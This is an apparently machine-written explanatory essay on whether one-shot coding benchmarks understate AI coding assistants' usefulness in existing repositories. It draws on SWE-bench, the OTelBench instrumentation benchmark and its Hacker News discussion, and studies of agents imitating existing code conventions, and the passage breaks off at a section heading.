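# Do one-shot coding benchmarks understate how useful AI assistants are in existing codebases?

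## What does a one-shot coding benchmark measure?

A coding benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks with automatic grading. AI companies publish scores when they release a model, and other people use them as a rough guide to how well the model programs. Many benchmarks are one-shot, meaning the model gets one instruction and one attempt for each task, with no human feedback.

Some engineers think one-shot coding benchmarks understate how useful AI assistants are at work, where an assistant usually starts with an existing project and can use its frameworks, conventions and earlier solutions. Other engineers expect a big project to make the same job harder, because there is more code to misread and more to break. Benchmarks differ a great deal in how much existing code they give the assistant, so it helps to know what a benchmark run consists of before taking a side.

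### From task to score

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) converts more than 80 benchmarks to a single format, in which each task has an instruction, an environment, tests and a solution. The instruction is the text the model reads. The environment is the computer the model works on, including any files it holds at the start. The tests are programs that run the finished code and check its behaviour. The solution is a known correct answer, included for the benchmark's builders. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recommends in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that builders write a solution for each task to prove that the task can be solved.

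A language model by itself only produces text, so it needs software called a harness to read files, run commands and edit code. Claude Code and Codex are harnesses. A model working through one is called an agent.

Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page explains how the research group runs the benchmark, which consists of 500 real bug reports and feature requests, called issues, from open-source Python projects. For each issue, Epoch AI loads the project's repository (its stored files and history) into a container with no network connection. It deletes all history later than the issue, which includes the real fix. The prompt contains the issue, the available tools, a token budget and an instruction not to change the tests. The model then takes one action, such as running a command or editing a file, reads the output, and picks the next action. It can use up to two million tokens (word fragments)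 of new reading and writing. Epoch AI has seen models reach that limit only when something goes badly wrong, such as getting stuck in a loop. When the model finishes, Epoch AI runs unit tests, small checks of individual behaviours, on the changed code.

The most important tests are hidden tests, meaning the model cannot see them. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) lists what the evaluator withholds, including the human-written fix and the tests that came with it. Some tests failed before the fix and should now pass. Others passed before and should still pass, which catches fixes that break something else. If any test fails, the task counts as unsolved. The pass rate is the share of attempts that satisfy the benchmark's tests.

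The harness affects the score. Brand and Denain report that Claude 3.7's score on this benchmark rose from 62.3% to 70.2% with a custom harness. Shi and colleagues compared eight models, each in two harnesses, on 54 benchmarks, and found that the spread between models was about five times the spread between harnesses. The model therefore matters more, but a published score reflects both the model and the harness, so an engineer who uses the same model in a different tool may get a somewhat different score.

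### What surrounds the task

Early benchmarks gave the model almost no surrounding code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten Python problems. The model gets the opening line of a function and a short description of what it should do, and has to write the rest. In one sample problem, the function must add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. An average of 7.7 tests per problem then check the result. Codex, the paper's OpenAI model (OpenAI later reused the name for its harness), solved 28.8% of the problems with one try at each. Shi and colleagues describe function-level and contest problems as near saturation, meaning that the best models solve nearly all of them, so HumanEval is now of historical interest. It is still the clearest example of a bare task, one in an empty or very small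 program with no framework, conventions or similar code to follow.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) moved testing into existing projects. Each of its 2,294 tasks, drawn from 12 popular Python repositories, pairs an issue with the pull request (a code change submitted for review) that resolved it. The model receives the issue, which averages about 195 words, and the whole codebase as it stood before the fix, which averages 3,010 files and 438,000 lines, excluding tests. The human fix adds or removes about 33 lines. These are embedded tasks, meaning tasks inside an existing repository with its structure, libraries and examples.

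Claude 2, the best model in the original SWE-bench paper, solved 1.96% of the tasks. Anthropic says models have since gone from 40% to over 80% within one year on SWE-bench Verified. That version excludes tasks that human reviewers found to have unclear descriptions or unfair tests, so its scores are not directly comparable with the original 1.96%. Most of the remaining tasks are small. Brand and Denain cite annotators' estimates that an experienced engineer who knew the code would need under 15 minutes for 39% of them, and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%.

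Other benchmarks have the agent build a whole program in an empty folder. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) has 17 such tasks, derived from real open-source projects. In one, the agent writes a reader for TOML, a configuration file format, and must let users swap in their own converter for decimal numbers without changing how the program reads whole numbers. The agent gets a product requirements document and an interface contract, which fixes how other programs will call the software but leaves the internal design open. It has two hours to write and test the program however it likes. The evaluators then copy its folder into a fresh container and run hidden tests, and they never tell the agent the outcome. A task counts as solved only if every test passes. GPT-6 Astra solved 15 of the 17 tasks in the Codex harness, and on one of its two failures it passed 505 of 507 tests. The same model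 solved 12 in another harness, OpenCode, though each task was run only once, so some of that gap could be luck. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., 2026) has 200 similar tasks, in which the agent gets a working program and its documentation and has to write source code that behaves the same way.

The amount of existing code in a task and the amount of detail in its instructions vary independently. A Zero2Repo agent, for example, starts with an empty folder but gets a document that covers normal operation, boundary conditions and failure cases for every feature.

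The main benchmarks for coding agents no longer test isolated functions, as HumanEval did. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) sorts them into four families: fixing an issue in an existing repository, tasks in a command-line terminal, very long tasks of mixed types, and building a whole program or library from scratch. Even a test of single functions can use real projects. *PolyCodeEval* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes tasks from 58 open-source repositories by removing the whole repository, everything except a skeleton of files and interfaces, the contents of one file, or the body of one function. Other benchmarks fall in between, such as OTelBench, the subject of Quesma's *Benchmarking OpenTelemetry*, where the agent adds monitoring code to services of only about 300 lines.

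Not every benchmark sets a bare task, which limits the engineers' argument. A lack of surrounding code might explain a low score on Zero2Repo, but it cannot explain one on SWE-bench, where the model has the entire project to work with. Anyone who thinks SWE-bench scores are too low needs a different reason.

### What "one-shot" means

People use "one-shot" for at least three conditions: a single attempt, no human feedback, and no examples. A test can impose any of these without the others.

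In its older technical sense, "one-shot" refers to the number of examples in the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, called a test one-shot when the prompt contained one worked demonstration and zero-shot when it contained only an instruction. In everyday usage, a "one-shot" prompt now tends to contain no demonstration. The distinction is less clear inside a repository, where the prompt may contain no examples while the project contains dozens, because earlier programmers solved similar problems there. A model that finds such a precedent in the existing code has an example that nobody put in the prompt.

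A single attempt is less restrictive than it sounds. The agent in Epoch AI's loop can run its code, watch it fail and repair it for as long as the budget lasts, and all of that is one attempt. What it cannot do is submit, learn that the hidden tests failed, and submit again. Evaluators do often run the same task several times, but Anthropic explains this as a way to get more consistent results, since a model's output varies from run to run. The usual headline figure, pass@1, is still the success rate on a first try. (A separate statistic, pass@k, credits the model if any of k tries succeeds.)

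"One-shot" can also mean that the model gets no feedback from a user. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the term in this sense to SWE-bench-style tests, which have plenty of surrounding code but give the full task description at the start and include no user replies. Real users, it points out, reveal what they want gradually and correct the agent as it works. Such a correction could rescue a failed attempt, but one-shot tests also make the task easier by giving the model the complete description. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) compares single-turn tasks with versions in which a simulated user starts out vague and discloses the requirements gradually. The best models solved roughly 50% of the single-turn tasks and 25% of the user-driven ones. User comments are therefore a reason to think one-shot scores are too low when they repair a wrong answer, but not when they supply requirements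 the one-shot model had from the start.

### The context claim and the transfer claim

"One-shot benchmarks understate how useful assistants are in existing codebases" combines two claims that need separate evidence.

The context claim is that a model succeeds more often on an embedded task than on the matching bare task. A fair comparison keeps the job, the model, the harness and the standard of success the same and changes only the code around the job. Codex solved 28.8% of HumanEval in 2021 and Claude 2 solved 1.96% of SWE-bench in 2023, but this difference doesn't show that surrounding code hurts, because the jobs are different. HumanEval includes tasks such as adding up odd numbers, while SWE-bench includes tasks such as repairing a web framework.

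Transfer here means how well a benchmark result predicts results in real engineering work. The engineers' complaint, the transfer claim, is that benchmark scores understate a model's real usefulness.

In an invented example, the context claim can be true while the transfer claim is false. A company wants 100 small additions to its web services, such as recording how long each request takes. A tester first sets each one as a bare task in a tiny standalone program, and the model passes 40. The tester then sets the same 100 tasks in the company's repository, which has similar features to copy and middleware, shared code that handles every request to a service, so a feature added there applies to all requests. The model now passes 60, so the context claim is true, with a gain of 20 points. The company's engineers review the 60 passing changes, accept 30, and reject the rest for duplicating existing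 code or ignoring the house style. If usefulness means accepted code, it is 30%, and the bare benchmark's 40% was too high.

Both claims would be true if the engineers had accepted 50 of the changes. Suppose instead that the extra code had misled the model, so that it passed only 35 in the repository, but a round of review comments had then raised the number accepted to 55. The context claim would then be false and the transfer claim true.

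### Four measures of usefulness

The example took "useful" to mean "accepted", which is a choice. Other measures are available and they can disagree with each other.

Working code, meaning a change that does its job in the project, is closest to what benchmarks already score. Passing tests are good but imperfect evidence that code works. OpenAI notes that tests from a real pull request can be too strict, since developers wrote them to check one specific change. Brand and Denain warn that code can also pass the tests and still introduce a bug that no test covers.

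A project's maintainers decide which code changes to accept. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests (METR, 2026). The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025. METR does not treat the rejection rate as a fundamental limit on what agents can do, because the agents had one attempt each, while a human developer would normally revise after a review.

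A one-shot benchmark involves no developer, so its pass rate doesn't measure how much time an assistant saves one. A wrong answer might take two minutes to spot or an afternoon to untangle, and the slower kind can cancel out the time saved by several correct answers. METR notes that in its early-2025 study, open-source developers worked more slowly with AI, at a time when the best models could complete 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified issues on their own.

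Software shipped is the number of features and releases that reach users. Faster coding may not increase that number if releases are delayed by review, testing or a decision about what to build.

If usefulness means how often an assistant's code works or is accepted, it can be expressed as a percentage and compared directly with a benchmark score. METR makes this kind of comparison when it asks whether a 60% score means that a model can resolve 60% of real open-source issues. Time saved and software shipped are measured in different units, so a 60% pass rate can't be higher or lower than three hours saved per week. For these measures, the claim that benchmarks understate usefulness has to mean, more loosely, that people who go by the score expect less help from an assistant than they would actually get.

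## Where did the claim arise?

In January 2026 Quesma, a company that supplies AI developers with evaluations, published OTelBench, a coding benchmark on which the best model succeeded in 29% of its attempts. Programmers argued about the result in the Hacker News thread *OTelBench* (2026), which a user named stared opened on January 29. One commenter, hobofan, wrote that the benchmark's one-shot nature "isn't that reflective of the actual utility". In hobofan's experience, models do a great job of adding this kind of code to most of a project once the repository has the initial setup and a handful of examples.

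That comment makes the transfer claim and gives the context claim as the reason. Others in the thread expected the opposite, that a large codebase would lower the scores further.

### What the models had to do

A large web service often consists of many small programs, or microservices, that send each other requests. When a user clicks "Log in", one program may receive the click, a second check the password and a third fetch the account from a database. Each program keeps its own log, so an engineer investigating a failed login has to work out which log lines belong to that click. Distributed tracing solves this with a trace ID, a label that each program passes to the next with its requests. Each program also records its own steps, called spans, with their start and end times, and sends them to a central store. The engineer can then open one trace and see the whole login in order. If a program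 fails to pass the ID on, the trace breaks there.

OpenTelemetry is the industry's standard set of tools for this, and engineers call the work of adding it to a program instrumentation. Quesma expected instrumentation to suit AI agents because it is long and tedious but has clear specifications and is easy to test.

OTelBench has 23 scored tasks in 11 programming languages. Quesma gave each of 14 models three attempts at every task, for a total of 966 runs costing $522. In a typical task, the agent received a service of about 300 lines and could edit files and run commands in a Linux terminal. The models used a harness named Terminus-2 by default, according to Quesma's public repository for the benchmark, *otel-bench*.

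The instructions were brief. For one Go task, the prompt was "Add OTEL tracing to all microservices", with four requirements. The instrumentation had to follow conventions and good practice, fit the business the services were for, send traces to an address held in a standard setting, and use a recent version of the OpenTelemetry library. Hidden tests then ran the services and failed any code that produced malformed traces, even if it compiled. The tests checked the names of the spans, which span had caused which, and whether the trace ID had passed from one service to the next.

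### The results

Claude Opus 4.5 came first in January 2026 with 29%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 26% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 22%. Grok 4 scored 4%. Results varied a lot by language. The average across all models was 37% in C++, partly because one of the three C++ tasks was easier, and 20% in Go. No model solved any of the five Java, Ruby, Swift and Erlang tasks.

Quesma has not added newer models to OTelBench, so these figures have not changed. On October 24, 2026, the benchmark's leaderboard, *Can AI instrument OpenTelemetry?*, still listed the same 14 models, led by Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. GPT-6 Astra has no OTelBench score. The 29% therefore describes the models of 2025, and a current model may score much higher.

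In its press release of January 20, 2026, Quesma compared the model's 29% on OTelBench with its 80.9% on SWE-bench. The gap could come entirely from the difference in tasks, since OTelBench asks for a new feature in 11 languages, with a library that many models handled badly. The comparison therefore doesn't establish the context claim, even though the model did much better in SWE-bench's big repositories than in OTelBench's tiny services.

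Quesma describes one common failure. A test program simulates a user who runs a search, receives a token that identifies the search, and uses the token to fetch the results. The program then tries to fetch results with an invalid token and gets an error. Quesma counts these three requests as two user actions, so a correct solution produces one trace for the successful search and another for the failed fetch. Models sometimes put all three requests into a single trace, so an engineer looking into the error would find it mixed up with the successful search.

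The number of traces depends on where the client, the program that sends the requests, begins a new one. If it begins a trace only once, at launch, all three requests share an ID. If it never begins one, each request gets its own ID and there are three traces. The client produces two traces if it begins one at the start of each user action. Quesma's *go distributed context propagation* covers what appears to be the same task and lists both mistakes as typical. The 14 models made 42 attempts at it, and the only one that passed was by GLM-4.7, which ranked eighth overall.

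Quesma's explanation is that the models instrumented every request mechanically, without considering what the user was doing. A Hacker News commenter, ripped_britches, doubted that a person would do better, and asked why the second fetch should count as a separate trace when the instructions didn't cover the point. The client's code does put the two actions in separate blocks, which hints that they belong in separate traces. Still, one pass in 42 could result from either a very hard task or an underspecified one.

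### Two opposite predictions

Quesma considered the tasks in its benchmark trivial compared with real ones. It wrote that services at work are massive, poorly documented and full of old code, and that models that fail on 300 lines of clean Go "cannot handle production". The commenter jakozaur made the same argument on Hacker News, writing that the benchmark used very small services, sometimes only two, so the success rate would be lower on more realistic tasks with large codebases and more microservices.

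Another commenter, ndriscoll, replied that a model should do better in a large codebase. Such a codebase would already have a stack of HTTP middleware, so the model could add tracing as one more layer. Someone might already have published a suitable layer for the framework in use. In a bare microservice, the model would have to build all this from scratch.

The two commenters were partly talking about different things. Jakozaur's realistic task has more surrounding code and more services to instrument. The extra services make the job itself bigger, since 50 services mean 50 places to lose the trace ID. Ndriscoll was imagining the same job in an existing codebase. Both could be right, because a model might trace one service more easily inside a mature repository than on its own, and still fail more often when it has to trace 50.

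Quesma also suggested that scores were low because models have had few examples of instrumentation to learn from in training. Instrumentation is standard in industry but uncommon in open-source projects, and the applications where reliability matters most are in the private repositories of companies such as Apple and Netflix. This explanation, perhaps unintentionally, helps ndriscoll's side, because an assistant working inside one of those repositories could read the examples that its training lacked.

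### The same job with and without middleware

Ndriscoll's argument is easier to judge with some code. These sketches use a simplified form of Go. The first is a bare service that answers requests at two web addresses:

```go
func main() {
    handle("/search", search)
    handle("/result", result)
    listen(8080)
}
```

To trace it, a model has to write the setup as well as the tracing:

```go
func main() {
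    exporter := newExporter(env("OTEL_EXPORTER_OTLP_ENDPOINT")) // where traces go
    provider := newTracerProvider(exporter, "results-service")
    defer provider.shutdown()      // on exit, send any traces still waiting
    setPropagator(traceContext)    // read trace IDs and pass them on

    handle("/search", traced("search", search))
    handle("/result", traced("result", result))
    listen(8080)
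}
```

The real setup is more finicky, because the model has to correctly name the library package that each piece comes from. The small Go test application in Coroot's *OpenTelemetry for Go measuring the overhead* imports at least five OpenTelemetry packages.

Many OTelBench failures happened in this setup. In the task described in Quesma's *java microservices*, models called for packages that don't exist and misused real functions. Quesma's *Erlang Microservices Instrumentation* gives the example of a model that requested a nonexistent version of a package, 1.4.2. The Ruby solutions often got as far as compiling and running, but Quesma's *Ruby Microservices Instrumentation* reports that no traces arrived, because the model had set the wrong address, not started the exporter properly, or left out the step that sends the last traces before the program exits.

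Now take a larger service that already has a middleware stack:

```go
func main() {
    router := newRouter()
    router.use(tracing)           // the new line
    router.use(logging)
    router.use(authentication)
    addRoutes(router)             // 80 existing addresses, unchanged
    router.listen(8080)
}
```

Each request goes through the layers from top to bottom before reaching the code that answers it, so one new line covers all 80 addresses. The lines for logging and authentication also show the model fairly clearly where to add tracing.

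The stack saves less work than the single line suggests, though, because code still has to create the exporter, set the address and send the last traces on exit. If the repository has logging and authentication but has never had tracing, the model must write all of that code, and it can make the same mistakes as the models in the Java, Erlang and Ruby tasks. If a neighbouring service already sends traces, the model can copy the package versions and settings from it. Hobofan was describing this second situation, with the initial setup done and examples in place, which is much more favourable than the one ndriscoll described.

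A stack also makes it possible for the model to put tracing in the wrong place. If the model adds it at the bottom of the list, below authentication, the authentication layer turns away a user with a wrong password before the request reaches the tracing layer, and the failed login leaves no trace. This can't happen in the bare service, which has no other layers.

The stack would not prevent the merged traces either. Server middleware reads the trace ID in each incoming request and continues that trace, so if the client sends the same ID three times, the server records one trace. To get this right by following existing code, a model would need to find client code in the repository that starts a new trace for each user action.

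### What other engineers reported

The commenter derfurth had recently used Claude Code to add OpenTelemetry to a project of about 200,000 lines. At first it had problems like those in Quesma's post, with spans attached to the wrong parents. Derfurth then wrote some light documentation and designed a thin wrapper, a small layer of the project's own code between the application and the OpenTelemetry library. The wrapper accepts only a fixed list of event types, so a model can no longer create spans ad hoc. The job took about a day, and new features have since had working tracing without further effort.

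This story gives some support to both sides. The first attempt failed despite the 200,000 lines already there, which counts against the expectation that a large codebase helps merely by being large. The model did well, as hobofan would have predicted, once a person had written a small amount of code and text for exactly this purpose. The story doesn't show how much the wrapper and the documentation each contributed, so either one might account for most of the improvement.

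Another Hacker News commenter, dirtytoken7, proposed giving the models relevant documentation and examples during the task to see whether their weakness is in remembering the details of a library or in reasoning. A large change in scores would point to memory, and otherwise the problem would be reasoning. Dirtytoken7 had found that models do much better on operations work when the same codebase contains working instrumentation they can imitate. Quesma's failure notes suggest that both weaknesses are present, since an invented Erlang package is a lapse of memory and a merged trace is an error in reasoning.

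OTelBench tasks need internet access to run, however, so an agent could in principle have downloaded a library's manual from the terminal. If agents could do this and still invented packages, showing a model the right example may matter more than leaving the model to find it. Quesma does not report how often the agents looked anything up.

These comments are predictions and anecdotes. Jakozaur and ndriscoll were guessing about a test that neither had run. Hobofan, derfurth and dirtytoken7 were reporting from experience, but none of them gave a count of successes and failures, and people who have found a way to make a tool work are more likely to write about it. To settle the question for OTelBench, someone would have to test the same tracing task in a bare service and in a full repository, as researchers have done with other kinds of task.

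### Was the test fair?

Several commenters thought the score was low because the benchmark was flawed. If they were right, the 29% could understate the models' ability even in small services, and the lack of surrounding code would account for less of the low score.

NitpickLawyer looked through the files of a Python task and found that its tests searched for the words "order", "stock" and "gateway", though the prompt gave no naming rules. But Quesma's *Go Microservices Instrumentation* lists those as the names of the three services in the Go version of the task, and the Python version very likely uses the same ones, so a model could find them by reading the code. Quesma's *Python Microservices Instrumentation* records that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each passed all three attempts at the Python task, so the unstated names did not make it impossible. Seven of the 14 models never passed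 it.

0xbadcafebee objected to the prompt for the Go tracing task, which had no concrete goals, no mention of testing and no description of success. Yet this task, Quesma's *Go Microservices Tracing*, was one of the easier ones in the benchmark, and seven of the 14 models passed every attempt. A related Go task also required logging, a specific library version and services that keep working when nothing receives their traces. Only GPT-5.2 passed it every time, and 12 models never passed it. A more detailed prompt often adds requirements, so a short prompt can't be the main reason for the low scores.

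The short prompt's instruction to match "conventions" creates a subtler problem. In an established repository, the model can work out what that means from how the other services name their spans. With 300 lines of code, it has little to look at and has to guess which of several reasonable conventions will pass the tests.

Quesma described all the tasks as simple for humans. Several engineers disagreed, including one with more than 20 years of experience who had found OpenTelemetry painful to set up in Go. Quesma had not yet added worked solutions to the benchmark's repository, so some tasks that no model passed may be unsolvable. In one model's log, Quesma lists a Java task that took 121 minutes and cost $0.00 on average, which looks more like a technical fault than a failure of the model.

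At least one of the 23 tasks Quesma counted was faulty. Its environment "is broken and needs fixing", according to Quesma's *go microservices traces simple*, and all 14 models scored zero on it. The effect on the headline figure is small. Quesma's task-by-task results for Claude Opus 4.5 work out to 20 passes in 69 attempts. Excluding the three attempts at the broken task would raise its score from 29% to 30%.

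## Why would existing code make a task easier?

Existing code could make a task easier in ways besides providing middleware, which is ndriscoll's example. A repository can also settle design choices, supply details the instruction leaves out, show how to use the right version of a library, and provide checks that catch mistakes. These help only if the model finds the relevant code and that code is good.

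### What existing code provides

Almost every programming task leaves some design choices open, and existing code can show which to make. Suppose a model has to write the part of a web service that returns one task from a to-do list. It could reasonably return the task's ID as a number, 1, or as text, "1", but if the programs that read the answer expect text, a number may break them. In an empty folder the model has to guess, but if similar functions in a repository all return text, it can copy them. A new project can also leave the programming language open. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) had models start projects that called for a fast language such as C++ or Rust, and the models used Python in 58% of cases. A model that adds a feature to an existing Rust project is unlikely to make that mistake.

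Instructions also leave out requirements. In *SWE-RPG*, Zhou, Chong and colleagues (2026) compared 163 real bug reports and feature requests with the changes developers eventually made. On average, each request left out about 4.5 important points. In one report, OpenRefine, a program for cleaning up data, removed spaces at the edges of cells when importing TSV (tab-separated) files, even if the user had turned this off. The report didn't mention that CSV (comma-separated) files had to keep working as before. But the importer's code has a separate branch for TSV, which gives a programmer who reads it a good clue that the fix belongs only there.

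Agents often miss such clues. They solved 31.5% of these tasks on average, and Zhou and colleagues name unstated requirements as the main bottleneck. The CSV requirement also exists only because OpenRefine already imports CSV files. A model writing a TSV reader from scratch would have no CSV importer to break, so the existing code created the problem that its clue helps solve.

Library versions are another source of mistakes, because a model may have learned a different version from the one the project uses. One task in *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) requires a mathematical function that newer versions of PyTorch provide as `torch.special.i0`. With older versions, the programmer has to call `scipy.special.i0` from another library. One coding assistant got this wrong even though it could search the web. If another file in the project had already called the right function, the assistant could have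 copied the call.

*NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested which kind of information helps a model most with an unfamiliar library function. It used 1,670 Python tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model, had failed three times in a row without help. The model solved 3.2% of them when the prompt included a description of the function's behavior, 43.0% with the function's name and parameters, 50.0% with its source code, and 67.2% with usage examples. Five other models, none larger than 32 billion parameters, also did better with examples than with names and parameters.

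A repository that already uses a library is full of usage examples, which supports hobofan's side of the argument. In this experiment, though, the right example was already in the prompt, whereas an agent in a repository has to find it. When Liu and colleagues had a search tool pick from information about many functions, the model did worse, even on tasks where the tool found the right function. Examples alone were also less adequate for functions whose parameters had changed between versions. The model solved 61.2% of those tasks with only examples and 71.4% when it also had the parameter list.

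Existing code can shrink the change the model has to make, as a middleware stack does when the task is to add tracing. Models succeed more often on small changes. In *MobileDev-Bench* (2026), which tests repairs to mobile apps, the human fix had a median length of 7 lines for the tasks that models solved and 106 lines for those they didn't. No model solved a task whose fix was longer than 500 lines. But long fixes tend to belong to hard problems, so this doesn't show that shortening a change makes it easier. Even a one-line change can be hard if the model has to understand a large program to know where the line goes. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) examined 12 tasks that no agent solved even though the fixes were simple. In 10 of them, the agents found the bug but made the change in the wrong layer of the program, which treated a symptom rather than the cause.

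Finally, an established project usually has tools that expose errors. In a typed language such as TypeScript, programmers declare what kind of data each function accepts, and the compiler reports code that passes text where a number belongs. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a project written partly in TypeScript and partly in Python, which doesn't require such declarations. When the team used Claude Opus, 41.7% of the TypeScript changes and 48.4% of the Python changes were fixes. When it switched to a weaker model on its own hardware, those figures rose to 63.3% and 86.8%. The gap with Opus could be chance, since there were only 48 TypeScript changes, and the team may also have used the two languages for different kinds of work.

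*ICAE-Bench* (2026) includes a more controlled test of this mechanism. The model GLM-5.1 had to build 50 small programs from vague requirements, and could ask a simulated user for details, including sample inputs with their correct outputs. In one condition, the folder also held these samples as ready-to-run test files. This raised the pass rate from 37.4% to 61.8%, even though the model uncovered slightly fewer of the hidden requirements. Much of the gain probably came from being able to run the samples and see what failed. Some may also have come from having every sample, since a model without the files could have neglected to ask for them all.

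An agent in an empty folder can write its own tests, but if it has misunderstood the task, the tests are likely to contain the same misunderstanding. In *FeatureArc* (2026), where agents add a series of features to a program, 73.8% of the stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Tests by earlier developers don't share the agent's misunderstanding, so they should be more useful for catching damage to old features. They can't check much of a new feature, because they were written before it existed.

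### A simple model

A made-up example shows how these benefits could trade off against the extra demands of a repository. Suppose a task involves ten decisions, the model has a 0.9 probability of getting each one right, independently of the others, and any mistake makes the attempt fail.

| Situation | Calculation | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Bare task with ten decisions | 0.9^10 | 35% |
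| The repository settles six of them | 0.9^4 | 66% |
| It also adds three constraints, each met with probability 0.8 | 0.9^4 × 0.8^3 | 34% |

A constraint here is a requirement such as "CSV import must keep working". Three constraints are enough to cancel the benefit of six settled decisions. With two, the chance of success would be 42%, and the repository would still help a little. Whether a repository helps therefore depends on how many decisions it settles and how many constraints it adds.

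The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption that mistakes are independent. A model that misreads how a program is organised may get several decisions wrong for the same reason. If all its mistakes fell in the same 10% of attempts, it would succeed at the bare task 90% of the time, not 35%. If every attempt instead contained exactly one mistake, it would never succeed, even though it would still get each decision right 90% of the time.

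Even without the independence assumption, settling a decision correctly can't make success less likely, and adding a constraint can't make it more likely, as long as the assistant handles everything else as well as before. But the sizes of the two effects and the net result could be very different.

Researchers use the same formula for long agent runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has a less than even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. It treats this as only a baseline, because agents sometimes recover from errors and steps affect one another. For example, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes were still in the text they were working from. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically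 confirmed law".

It is also hard to infer the underlying probabilities from success rates. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute the task would take a human. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. In 2026 Ord instead concluded that the risk falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates at different task lengths can't show whether it does. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same success rates as tasks whose risk falls, because the long tasks that agents complete are disproportionately easy ones. Zhao suggests running each task several times to get more information. Estimating the 0.9 and 0.8 in the example from pass rates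 alone would pose a similar problem.

### Do agents follow the code around them?

A repository can settle a design choice only if the model follows its existing code. *Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models do this in 5,625 trials with four agents: Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, and gpt-5.6-sol and gpt-6-sol in Codex.

Most of the trials used a small Python web service for managing tasks and projects. Three of its files create, update and list tasks, and three others do the same for projects. The agent had to add an endpoint (a web address that programs send requests to) that returns a single task. Zhu and colleagues chose six details of the code that a programmer could write in two equally correct ways, and their hidden tests accepted both.

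| Detail | Agents' usual choice with no precedent | Other option |
|---|---|---|
| ID format | number, `1` | text, `"1"` |
| Field names | `project_id` | `projectId` |
| Shape of the response | the data alone | the data inside a `data` wrapper |
| True/false names | `completed` | `is_completed` |
| Error handling | return the error directly | pass it to a central handler |
| Choosing a priority label | look it up in a table | a chain of if-statements |

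To find the agents' defaults, Zhu and colleagues removed all six endpoint files and left only the database code and basic setup. The agents made the usual choice in 359 of 360 runs. The researchers then put the files back, rewritten to use the other option throughout, and the agents chose that option, also in 359 of 360 runs.

The agents in the second experiment had instructions in their prompt to follow the conventions of the existing code. The result therefore partly reflects how well they follow instructions, and agents without that instruction might copy less. Contributors to many real projects get the same advice, though.

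The agents were much more selective when the files disagreed. If all three task files used the less usual option and all three project files didn't, the agents went with the task files in 347 of 360 runs, or 96%. (For the priority labels the test ran the other way round, with the usual option in the task files.) 

When only the project files used an option, the agents adopted it in 13 of 360 runs (4%). Failure to look at the files doesn't alone explain this, because in all 45 runs where Claude Sonnet was given project files with a different ID format, it had them in the text it was working from, and in 22 of those runs it explicitly discussed the conflict. The task files were both nearer to the new code and more closely related to it, so the experiment can't separate the effects of location and subject.

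Agents also adopted an option more often when more of the task files used it. They did so in 21% of runs when one task file used it, 49% when two did, and 96% when all three did. Which file held the example sometimes mattered more than the number of examples. With gpt-6-sol, moving two examples of text IDs to different task files changed adoption from none of 15 runs to all 15. With Claude Sonnet, one example of the `projectId` style in the file that lists tasks led to 11 adoptions in 15 runs, while two examples in the other task files led to none. The listing file may have mattered because listing tasks is the job most like returning one task, but the researchers didn't test this. Placement had no detectable effect in one of the four settings tested.

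A large repository with mixed conventions may therefore give an assistant less guidance than its size suggests. The experiment doesn't cover cases where the only example is far from the code being changed, such as when one service in a project has tracing and the next has none. An assistant might copy a distant example more readily when nothing nearby contradicts it.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to get agents to depart from the existing code. For two of the details and two of the agents, they asked in different ways for an option that none of the six files used. With no guidance, no run adopted that option. A code example in the prompt worked in 38 of 60 runs, and a written rule worked in 59. The comparison somewhat favours the rule, because only the rule included a statement that it took precedence over existing code. In a separate test, a rule in an instruction file, which the harness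 loads automatically, worked in all 60 runs. These results are consistent with the finding that examples work best for unfamiliar library functions, where the model needed to learn how to make a call. In these tests it already knew how to write both options and needed to know which to choose.

The main result held up in four open-source web services written in Python, Go and TypeScript. All 945 working solutions that the researchers could classify handled errors the way the nearby code did. For the structure of the response, 355 of 417 working solutions matched the nearby code. The other 62 followed the agents' default instead, leaving out a `data` wrapper that the nearby code used. Claude Sonnet left it out in all 30 of its runs in the Go project. A rule in the instruction file raised the number of working solutions with the requested wrapper from 0 of 120 to 117 of 120.

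These results show that agents imitate nearby code, but not that imitation makes their code more likely to work. Imitation couldn't have raised the pass rate for the six details in the table, because all 360 runs without any precedent passed the hidden tests. If the tests had required text IDs, all 60 runs without a precedent would have failed because they returned numbers. All 60 runs in a repository that used text IDs throughout returned text. Imitation can therefore raise a pass rate when the tests require a convention that the instruction doesn't mention. Experiments that measure correctness can show whether it does so in practice.

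### Agents copy bad code too

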